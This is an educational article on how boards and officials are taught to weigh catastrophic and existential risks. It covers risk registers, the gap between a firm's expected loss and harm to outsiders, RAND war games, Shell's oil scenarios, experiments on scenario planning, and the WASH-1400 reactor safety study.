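# How executives and boards are taught to assess catastrophic and existential risks from technology

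## What boards decide, and what counts as a catastrophic risk

Training in catastrophic risk for senior leaders is a loosely organised field of executive and public-sector education about rare events that could cause harm across the world, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It is meant for company directors, chief executives, their risk officers, legislators and senior officials, few of whom studied such events before taking office. The training began with the war games and scenario planning of the Cold War, later drew on lessons from nuclear and chemical accidents, and by 2026 included AI crisis exercises and courses for directors. Its designers have to work out which risks leaders should consider, how advanced AI compares with other dangerous technologies, and which teaching methods improve decisions.

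### The board and the risk register

A board is the group of directors who oversee a company's executives and are accountable for its long-term direction and risks. Under the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, directors guide strategy, review budgets, oversee large investments and acquisitions, and choose the chief executive and replace that person when necessary. They also set the company's risk appetite, which is the types and amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. Executives run the business within those limits. In a chemical company, for example, a plant manager decides when to service a valve, the chief executive decides how much all the plants may spend on maintenance, and the board decides whether the company should make a particular chemical beside a city at all.

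Many directors come from outside the company so that they can judge managers more objectively, but they usually know less about its operations than those managers do. Directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The OECD also expects them to consider workers, customers and affected communities, though it presents this as part of pursuing the company's long-term success. In some places, the law also gives directors a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to pay attention to it.

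A minister or senior official is in a different position from a board member. Ministers answer to a parliament and ultimately to voters, and a government can change the rules for every company, while a board controls only its own.

Directors learn of most risks second-hand. COSO, a committee sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations, publishes a well-known framework called *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017). It makes management responsible for handling risk and the board responsible for reviewing and challenging management's proposals. Enterprise risk management is the company-wide process that connects management and the board, and its basic document is the risk register, a running list of what could go wrong. An entry typically includes a description of the risk, its rough likelihood and impact, the planned response and the person responsible. Staff often place the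 entries on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity bands, though this method has known faults.

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) lays out a procedure for American agencies and companies in which staff at each level combine the risk registers from below, put the risks on a common scale and rank them. Senior leaders receive a "risk profile" that contains only the most significant risks, and they use it to allocate money and assign each risk an owner.

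COSO warns that enterprise risk management is more than a list of risks, and that people should use it when they choose a strategy. Few organisations seem to do this over long horizons. In spring 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), an accountants' association, and North Carolina State University surveyed 331 senior executives and board-level leaders. AICPA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026) reports that only 22% said their process explicitly gets leaders to think about risks five to ten years ahead, and 30% called their oversight mature or robust. Respondents were rating their own organisations, so these figures are probably too high, if anything. In an earlier edition of the survey, according to CPA Practice Advisor, 57% said that management reports top risks to the board, which suggests that a risk can be recorded in a register without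 any director hearing of it.

NIST uses the US government's definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. Similarly, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the UK's corporate governance code, expects boards to concentrate on "principal risks". The FRC's *Guidance on Risk Management Internal Control and Related Reporting* describes these as risks that can seriously affect the company's performance, prospects or reputation. Cyberattacks fit that description, and the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2025* (2025) found that 85% of the companies it examined listed cybersecurity as a principal risk. A disaster that killed millions of people outside the company but did the company little harm would not count as a principal risk under this definition.

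Since 1 January 2026 the UK code has also asked boards to declare in the annual report whether their material controls are effective, as the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* explains. That should make directors look harder at the risks already on their list, but it gives them no particular reason to add new ones.

### Global catastrophic and existential risk

The vocabulary for the largest disasters came from philosophy. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). Victims can recover from an endurable disaster or learn to live with it, while a terminal one kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that is both global and terminal,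 where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

A few years later, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used the broader term "global catastrophic risk" loosely for any risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses qualifies, even if some region escapes untouched, but one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage does not. They deliberately left the range between these vague. Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks.

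| Event | Global catastrophe? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake with 10,000 deaths | No | No |
| Influenza pandemic with 10 million deaths | Yes | No |
| World war with conventional weapons | Yes | No, because humanity could recover |
| Nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan | Probably, depending on the toll | No, for the same reason |
| All-out war between the US and Russia | Yes | Possibly; the effects on climate and civilisation are uncertain |
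| Worldwide tyranny | Yes | Only if it is permanent |

The last two columns differ in permanence. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death and both world wars, and humanity recovered from all of them. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might kill far fewer people and still count as existential.

Not everyone accepts this distinction. *Calamity Theory*, a book of criticism, argues in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* that Bostrom set the bar needlessly high and so treated mass suffering, including the great historical episodes of violence, as a lesser class of harm. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest separating extinction from other existential risks, because judgements about lost "potential" depend on what sort of future one thinks desirable. They also count the failure of critical global systems as a global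 catastrophe, which shifts attention from the death toll to systems such as food supply and communications. Philosophers have not settled on a definition. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value.

A board does not need to settle exactly where catastrophic risk ends and existential risk begins, because the harm from either would far exceed anything in a company's accounts. The distinction matters to directors mainly because after an existential catastrophe there would be no chance to investigate, change the rules or try again.

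### Why these risks are hard to teach

Management teachers like to work from cases, but catastrophic risks offer few or none. Asteroids are an exception. If the evidence shows impacts once in a thousand years on average, with no trend, Bostrom and Cirkovic consider it scientifically reasonable to put the chance of one next year at about 0.1%. Nobody can make a comparable count for a serious attack with biological weapons or for a global totalitarian regime, so estimates of those risks rest on analogy and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic still argue for including them, because a list limited to what statisticians can measure would omit many of the largest dangers. For human extinction, there can be no past cases to count. Bostrom points out that trial and error, which taught people to handle car accidents and epidemics, is useless for a disaster that can happen only once.

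A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year. A director would then have about a 96% chance (0.999^40) of never seeing one in a forty-year career. If the annual chance were 0.01%, that figure would be 99.6%. Forty quiet years are almost equally likely in either case, so the director's experience is almost no help in telling which chance is the true one. Yet at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster over a century is about 9.5%.

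Expected loss presents a different difficulty. Analysts calculate it by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. In an invented example, a country faces three hazards in a year: a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, a 1% chance of losing $20 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion. These add $100 million, $200 million and $1 billion to the expected loss. The rarest hazard accounts for more than three quarters of the total, yet a leader who ignored it would look right in 999 years out of 1,000.

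This is also the number that people know least about. If the probability of the trillion-dollar loss is really 0.01%, its contribution drops to $100 million, and if it is 1%, the contribution rises to $10 billion. Existential risks are even harder to estimate because the size of the loss is also disputed. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that it depends heavily on how much weight one gives to people who might live in the future, which data can't settle.

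A company that makes a global catastrophe less likely protects everyone, including people who never paid it anything. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and Bostrom notes that markets may supply too little of it.

### A loss capped by the firm's value

Consider a company worth $50 billion whose product carries a 0.1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. (That is in the vague zone between Bostrom and Cirkovic's two markers, but the reasoning only gets stronger above it.) Write *p* for the yearly probability, *H* for the harm and *V* for the value of the company. Society's expected loss is

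*p* × *H* = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

The company cannot lose more than it owns. Even if a court held it liable for all of the harm, it would go bankrupt and the victims would share what was left. So its own expected loss is

*p* × min(*H*, *V*) = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year,

where min(*H*, *V*) is the smaller of the two amounts. The other $950 million, or 95% of the total, falls on people outside the company.

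Now suppose the engineers propose a safeguard that would halve the probability and cost $200 million a year. It would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million a year and the company's expected losses by $25 million. Directors who consider only the company's balance sheet will reject it, and their arithmetic will be correct. By the same reasoning, they would pay at most $50 million a year to remove the danger altogether.

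Once the harm exceeds the company's value, further harm also adds nothing to the company's own loss. If the harm rises from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, society's expected loss goes up tenfold while the company's stays at $50 million. A risk register that measures impact on the company therefore rates a worldwide disaster as no more severe than a failed product that bankrupts the firm, and ranks the failed product higher if it is more likely. For a smaller company, worth $5 billion, the expected loss from the disaster is only $5 million.

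The example is crude. Directors may fear ruin more than the average loss suggests, and a catastrophe could harm them personally. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on all its other holdings, so it has a reason to want the safeguard even if this company does not. But $50 million is the most the company would expect to lose, and it would expect to lose less if nobody could trace the harm to it or if the law limited its liability. The net effect is hard to estimate, but it is unlikely to close a twentyfold gap.

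Better forecasting is therefore only part of what a course needs to teach. A board with a perfect estimate of *p* would still arrive at $50 million. Directors would need to see harm to outsiders as a separate figure and decide what to do about it. They have some freedom here, since the OECD recommends protecting directors from lawsuits over careful, good-faith decisions that carry clear short-term costs. But the protection it describes is for decisions they could reasonably expect to benefit the company in the long run.

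Governments can change a company's cost-benefit calculation, for instance by requiring a safeguard or by making the company insure against the full harm. This is the main reason to teach legislators and officials alongside directors. But politicians can also lack incentives to reduce these risks. The astronomer Martin Rees argues in the preface to the volume by Beard and colleagues that politicians accept a duty to prepare for floods and terrorist attacks, which are local and may come soon. Unless voters press them, they have little reason to act on global threats that will probably arrive after they leave office.

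Some universities now teach the subject to students who may later hold such posts. The University of Copenhagen's *Policy and Governance for Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks* is a master's course with 28 hours of classes, in which each student develops and defends a legal solution to one catastrophic risk. According to the course description, policymakers have often approached the topic hesitantly. Only master's students can enrol, so sitting ministers and directors have to learn about the subject elsewhere.

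## War games and scenario planning reach company leaders, 1950s to 1980s

By the early 1950s, American officials were preparing for a war between two nuclear powers, which nobody had ever fought. Officers had long rehearsed battles with war games, but the rules of those games were based on experience of real battles. Much of the search for a substitute for that experience took place at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation funded mainly by the US Air Force. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about what the substitute should be, so they built rival games.

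### Two games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. The mathematicians hoped to predict the results of American strategies. In their 1954 game, players jointly ran nineteen countries with simplified economies, and a table fixed the consequences of a nuclear attack. For example, an opening hydrogen-bomb strike destroyed 50% of the target's capital and 30% of both its population and its forces. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by bombing each other, and the player running an imaginary Middle Eastern power then occupied them both.

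Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and other social scientists at RAND thought this was ridiculous. In their version, specialists on each region played its governments and could attempt anything the referees found reasonable for that country. They submitted their moves in secret, and the referees might leak part of a move to the other side or distort it. A "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines, new technologies and the deaths of important people. RAND staff played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior State Department diplomats joined the last round, which took up nearly all the players' time for a month.

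Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to choose. Emery argues that the game's realism led to this restraint by engaging the players' emotions. That is plausible, but the two games had different players, rules and referees, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Emery grants that the mathematicians may simply have been testing the limits of their game.

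The role-playing version spread. By 1958 the State Department was considering it for training diplomats, and Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield ran games for officials and strategists. Bloomfield admitted in *Political Gaming* (1959), a lecture to the Army War College, that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games. The political scientist Reid Pauly later studied 26 games from 1958 to 1972, and Emery reports that players used nuclear weapons in only two of them. About 65% of 77 participants described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense".

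The most senior officials also played war games. In 1964 the Pentagon ran games on a possible bombing campaign against North Vietnam, with General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, among the players. The simulated bombing did not make North Vietnam give in, but the United States began the real campaign the next year.

Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, listed three uses for the game they had invented: educating the players, trying out a strategy in advance, and finding questions for research. The claim about education has the most support. A free-form game is a weak test of strategy because nobody can repeat it under the same conditions, and a crisis that ends peacefully might have ended differently with other players. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, tried to address this criticism with a more rigid computer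 game.

Games can still expose specific weaknesses. Averch and Lavin (1965), in *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, found that players acting as political leaders often failed to adapt their policies to the practical limits on commanding the military, so the forces did not do what the leaders had decided. RAND still designs such games, including the "Day After" exercises it now uses for AI crises.

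### Herman Kahn's scenarios

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, worked mostly on paper. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contained a table of seven possible outcomes for the United States, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. Kahn argued that these outcomes were very different and that preparation might affect which one occurred. Many readers found the book's calm tone repellent, but Kahn replied that refusing to think about nuclear war did nothing to prevent one.

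Kahn's main tool was the scenario, a hypothetical sequence of events written to show how each step led to the next and where somebody might have acted differently. It required a chain of causes that specialists could examine and criticise, but no past cases.

In 1961 Kahn left to found the Hudson Institute, which sold these methods to companies. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022). In 1967 two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in a Hudson exercise that looked ahead to the year 2000. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), Shell came away with two pictures of the future: a "Belle Epoque" of free trade and steady growth, and a "world of internal contradictions" in which governments intervened and the oil majors declined.

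### What Shell's managers saw before the 1973 oil shock

Shell's planning system at the time projected its business six years ahead, assuming "more of the same". *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (Wack, 1985), the first of two articles in the *Harvard Business Review*, explains how the planners replaced that system.

Their early attempts failed. In France, Wack combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's treatment of foreign oil companies, and got four futures too obvious to help with any decision. In 1971 the planners showed top management four worldwide scenarios with different oil prices and growth rates, but the executives could see no action to take.

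The team then studied the oil exporters one at a time and asked what each government would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain from higher prices. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. No exporter had both ample reserves and a use for all the money those reserves could bring in. Meanwhile, demand in the United States, Europe and Japan was rising fast. Wack concluded that a disruption was almost inevitable, and that only its timing and the response were uncertain.

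In September 1972 Shell's top management saw six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed a disruption of supply around 1975, which private companies, governments, or nobody might solve. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and was meant to show managers how much their usual plans took for granted. The planners called one of the B scenarios the "three-miracles" scenario. It required large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters willing to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no wars or accidents in a world without spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30% for each region. If those chances were independent, the chance of success in even three regions would be less than 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

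The presentation impressed its audience, and Shell decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. But Wack found that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The 1973 versions were therefore more direct. Planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their oil concessions, and told refiners and shippers that their industry was about to become slow-growing. The planners also included two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret having prepared too early.

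In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Wack writes that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to respond, which helped the company adjust faster. In its own history of the method, Shell (2013) credits the scenarios with billions of dollars in gains from selling refineries and other installations, or deciding not to replace them.

### What historians dispute

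Wack was writing about a planning team he had run, and he was a consultant by 1985. Shell's history is also the company's account of its own success. Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* argues that scenarios gained their authority from the "thought leadership" industry, in which companies relied on charismatic experts. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook doubts that Wack's work had much effect on Shell's operations and thinks the work matters more in business-school teaching than in business history.

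Turnbull disagrees, citing Wack's papers and British government records, which indicate that the scenarios influenced both the company and the response of Edward Heath's government. Turnbull also reports that Wack and Newland decided to frustrate senior executives for four or five days, until tension reached breaking point, because they believed this would make the executives more receptive.

In Andersson's account, Shell used its scenarios largely to persuade managers, governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. At the time, oil-producing countries were demanding control of their oil and environmentalists were talking about limits to growth. A scenario can be honest analysis and still serve its sponsor, so a board should ask who commissioned the scenarios it reads.

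It is also unclear how much scenario planning contributed to Shell's foresight. BP had foreseen a supply constraint in a study that Andersson dates to 1967, and other oil companies warned governments too. Shell's planners expected the disruption about two years later than it came. Wack admits that the events of October 1973 convinced managers who still had doubts. The scenarios may have helped Shell react quickly, but nobody can say how it would have done without them.

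### The method step by step

Consultants and business schools later taught a simpler procedure, often called "intuitive logics". It usually combines two uncertainties in a grid, much like the French exercise that disappointed Wack, so the quality of the result depends heavily on the research behind the grid. In the following invented example, a company makes machines that print DNA to order. Its customers currently send their orders to a central laboratory, which checks them for dangerous sequences.

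1. Choose the focal decision and a time horizon. The board must decide whether to sell a desktop machine that customers can use in their own laboratories over the next ten years.
2. List the driving forces, meaning anything outside the company that could change the result. These include the price of printing DNA, the skill needed to turn it into a working virus, screening laws, foreign competitors and public opinion.
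3. Separate what is nearly settled from what is uncertain, and pick the critical uncertainties, which are both important and hard to call. Suppose that falling prices look nearly certain. The board's advisers choose the skill required and the enforcement of screening.
4. Turn these into two axes with opposite ends. Making a dangerous virus either remains a job for specialists or becomes possible for amateurs, and governments either enforce screening everywhere or leave gaps.
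5. Write a story for each of the four combinations, explaining how the world got there from today.
6. Pick signposts, which are early signs that one story is coming true. A student team might repeat work that once needed a specialist laboratory, or a large country might drop its screening law. The board should agree in advance what it will do if it sees one.
7. Test each strategy against all four stories. Here the company could sell an unlocked machine, or a locked one that prints nothing until a central service has approved the sequence.

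| Story | Unlocked machine | Locked machine |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists only, screening enforced | Illegal to sell | Sells well |
| Specialists only, gaps in screening | Sells best, little harm | Loses sales to cheaper rivals |
| Amateurs can do it, screening enforced | Illegal to sell | Sells well, blocks most misuse |
| Amateurs can do it, gaps in screening | Sells well until someone uses one to start a pandemic | Not the source, but a rival's machine may be |

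The locked machine is the more robust choice because it does acceptably in three stories and avoids causing the disaster in the fourth. The last row shows that the company cannot make the world safe just by restraining itself. It may do more good by pressing governments to enforce screening, which would make the two stories with gaps less likely. The board would miss this if it recorded only the company's profits, for the same reasons that apply to risk registers.

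The procedure has changed little. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) still recommends developing very different futures from the most important outside forces and using them to test a strategy. The number of scenarios also matters. In the second of the 1985 articles, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, Wack recalls telling a futurist that a set of six was "impenetrable", and he also came to regard Shell's own six from 1972 as far too many.

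### Why planners refused probabilities

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. A scenario describes something that could happen, and a set of scenarios is meant to prepare a decision-maker for several outcomes. Wack's main complaint about forecasts was that they are usually right, so managers learn to trust them. Because forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, he argued, their forecasts fail at the moment of greatest change. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

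Planners also feared that executives who saw percentages would plan for the most likely scenario and ignore the rest. For an unprecedented event, a figure such as 15% might look much more exact than the evidence behind it.

Wack still relied on prediction. By 1973 the planners treated a large rise in oil prices as certain, which amounts to giving it a probability close to 100%. A board deciding whether a safeguard is worth $200 million a year also needs some idea of how likely the accident is, which four scenarios without probabilities can't provide. Forecasters have since developed methods for estimating the chances of unprecedented events.

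### The trouble with a good story

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman raised a deeper objection in 1983. Two events together can never be more likely than either one alone, but people often judge that they are, especially when the first seems to explain the second. They named this error the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, they asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second question described a special case of the first.

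If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance of happening (0.7^5). A listener who finds every step convincing may still think the scenario is more likely than not.

Planners reply that scenarios are not estimates of likelihood, and that presenting several competing stories prevents any one from dominating. Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. Managers are usually too sure of a single future, and vivid alternatives make them take other futures seriously. This argument has some merit, and the three-miracles scenario shows that detail can also make people more sceptical by making them count everything that has to go right. But managers will form their own opinions about likelihood even if planners give them no numbers, and the most vivid story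 may shape those opinions.

### What experiments have found

By 1981, 38% of the largest 1,000 American companies in one survey said they used scenarios, but researchers had hardly tested the method. It is hard to judge by results because many other things affect how a decision turns out. Experimenters have therefore mostly measured changes in judgement. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments, all on students.

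Two studies found that scenarios had opposite effects on confidence. In Schoemaker's 1993 study, which had no control group, MBA students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after working with scenarios, suggesting that they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found that psychology undergraduates became more confident in fifty-year forecasts of matters such as world population after reading scenarios. The undergraduates may have known less about their subject than the MBA students did about theirs, which could explain the difference.

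The third experiment, reported in Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), had more encouraging results. It tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

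Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, with company heads, transport executives and government planners among the participants. Each expert judged a list of possible investments, such as roads and ports, over a thirty-year horizon. The experts then worked through one scenario, which the researchers had assigned partly at random, and judged the investments again. After hearing about all the scenarios, they judged them a third time.

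In the second workshop, 69.5% of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. Each expert saw a single scenario, and opinions tended to shift in its direction. Of the changed judgements about investments that looked useful in the expert's scenario, 63% became more favourable. Of those about investments that looked wasteful, 69% became less favourable. This fits the worry about vivid stories, since the experts were meant to advise on the whole range of possible futures and had not chosen their scenarios. In the third workshop, 27 experts saw several scenarios and became more willing to keep their options open. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%.

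None of the workshops had a control group, so some people may have changed their answers only because they saw the same question twice. The experts whose opinions changed also belonged to the group that had judged the investment useful in the scenario, so that result is a little circular. The experts who were surest beforehand changed their judgements least. In both workshops where researchers measured this, only about 36% of the most confident judgements changed after one scenario.

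Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, found a similar limit in a laboratory business game that players could win only by changing strategy. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to switch, but the exercise helped less if their old strategy had worked very well. This is discouraging for catastrophic risks, because a board with a long record free of disasters has only seen its old strategy succeed.

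A scenario exercise can make things worse. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, a comparison of one successful and one failed exercise, suggests that managers who see only threatening futures and no good alternative may cope with the stress by delaying, passing responsibility to others or defending the failing strategy. A course that frightens directors therefore also needs to show them what they can do about the risks.

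The wording of the instructions also matters. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports a controlled experiment in which participants assigned values to extreme outcomes. Those asked for "plausible" values gave about the same ones as those asked for "probable" values, while asking for "surprising" values produced more extreme answers. Teachers usually tell scenario groups to keep their stories plausible, so the groups may leave out the rarest disasters.

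## Nuclear and chemical accidents change what senior leaders are taught, 1975 to 2012

While Shell's planners declined to assign probabilities to the future, American nuclear regulators badly wanted to know the probability of a major accident. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate of the damage that a severe reactor accident could cause. The estimate was alarming, and nobody could say how unlikely such an accident was. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the AEC's successor, some experts refused to guess because a guess would imply that the true probability could be known. A 1965 update estimated greater damage because reactors had become larger, and the AEC did not publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the update in 1970, the AEC refused and promised a new study instead.

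### Multiplying through a chain of failures

The new study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its document number, WASH-1400. (The commission, or NRC, had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work.)

By then American commercial reactors had run for a combined 200 years or so, and none had melted its fuel. For a rare disaster like a meltdown, such a short clean record was weak evidence of safety.

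Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by multiplying the probabilities of the failures in each chain that could cause it. It uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a single system and traces back through all the ways it could happen. Engineers had records of how often pumps, valves and operators failed, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if nobody had seen it fail.

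In an invented example, an emergency cooling system fails if its valve sticks or if neither of its two pumps starts. The valve sticks 0.75% of the time. Each pump fails to start 5% of the time, so both fail 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Adding the two probabilities gives the system a 1% chance of failing each time it is needed.

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years and has two such emergency systems, A and B. The operators need B only if A fails, so the event tree has three paths.

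| Path | Calculation | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | About once in 10 years |
| A fails, B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | About once in 1,000 years |
| A and B both fail, and the fuel melts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |

The last row is correct only if B is no more likely to fail when A fails. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Suppose a shared cause like this disables A and B together once in 1,000 demands. This adds a meltdown risk of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, a year, which is ten times the risk from separate failures. The combined risk is about one meltdown in 9,000 years.

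Buying a third emergency system would hardly help. It would cut the risk from separate failures to 1 in 10 million a year, but if the same bad maintenance could disable all three systems, the total risk would still be about 1 in 10,000. Halving the risk from that shared cause would bring the total down to about 1 in 17,000 with only two systems. A director who hears that a plant has three backups therefore learns little about its safety without also knowing what could disable all three.

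Shared causes of failure concern leaders in particular because many begin above the engineers who look after each system. The engineer responsible for one pump may not know that executives have approved using the same contractor for every pump, or a budget cut that has delayed maintenance across the site.

Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could no longer monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs before they could shut the reactor down safely.

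### A very small number and its critics

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors expected by 1980, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 per year. The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. The toll depended on how much radioactivity escaped, which way the wind carried it and how many people lived there, and the team calculated it for 140,000 combinations of these factors.

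It presented them as curves of frequency against number of deaths. Each point on such a curve gives the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a certain number of people. This tells a leader more than an average does. A technology that kills one person every year has the same average toll as one that kills 10,000 people every 10,000 years, but the curves look entirely different. Some of the study's figures were:

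| Cause | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | Once in 7 years | Once in 200 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |
| 100 nuclear reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1 million years |

These comparisons filled the executive summary, the part that politicians and the public were most likely to read. The reactor curves counted only people who would die soon after an accident. Later, the summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would also cause about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. It put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

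After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the stated range of error was too narrow. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of failures with shared causes. They also noted that no one can prove that an event tree includes every important path. Science Applications, Inc. defended the study in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, arguing that the study's meltdown estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the range of error was too narrow, by a factor of 13.

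Lewis's group nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever establish with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, as its chairman told Congress (Hendrie 1979). NRC staff could still use the method to compare designs or find the weakest part of a plant. A board can sensibly treat such numbers the same way, because an error that affects two designs equally does not change which is safer.

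Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A pump in the normal cooling system failed, and an unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but an indicator in the control room made it appear closed. Operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps that the reactor needed. Very little radiation reached the public.

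The accident improved the study's reputation in one respect. Before 1975 regulators had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human error mattered more. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was not acting on this finding. But Rasmussen's team, which had studied a plant of a different design, had not identified the path the accident took, in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps.

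The main estimate, one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, held up less well. American reactors had probably run for about 400 reactor-years by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown so soon was about 2%, or about 10% if the true rate was five times higher. One partial meltdown proves little, but it is more consistent with the reviewers' complaint than with the summary's confidence.

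The NRC repeated the exercise for five plants in 1990 with 15 more years of data and found similar but somewhat lower risks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, still argued that such assessments assumed workers would make far fewer mistakes than they had at real plants. Engineers now use the method well beyond nuclear power, and some have tried to apply it to AI models.

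### The nuclear industry grades its chief executives

A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, as well as obey stricter government rules. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the trade newsletter NEI Insight (1999), Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, later said the utilities had learned from the accident that obeying regulations did not guarantee safety and that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us".

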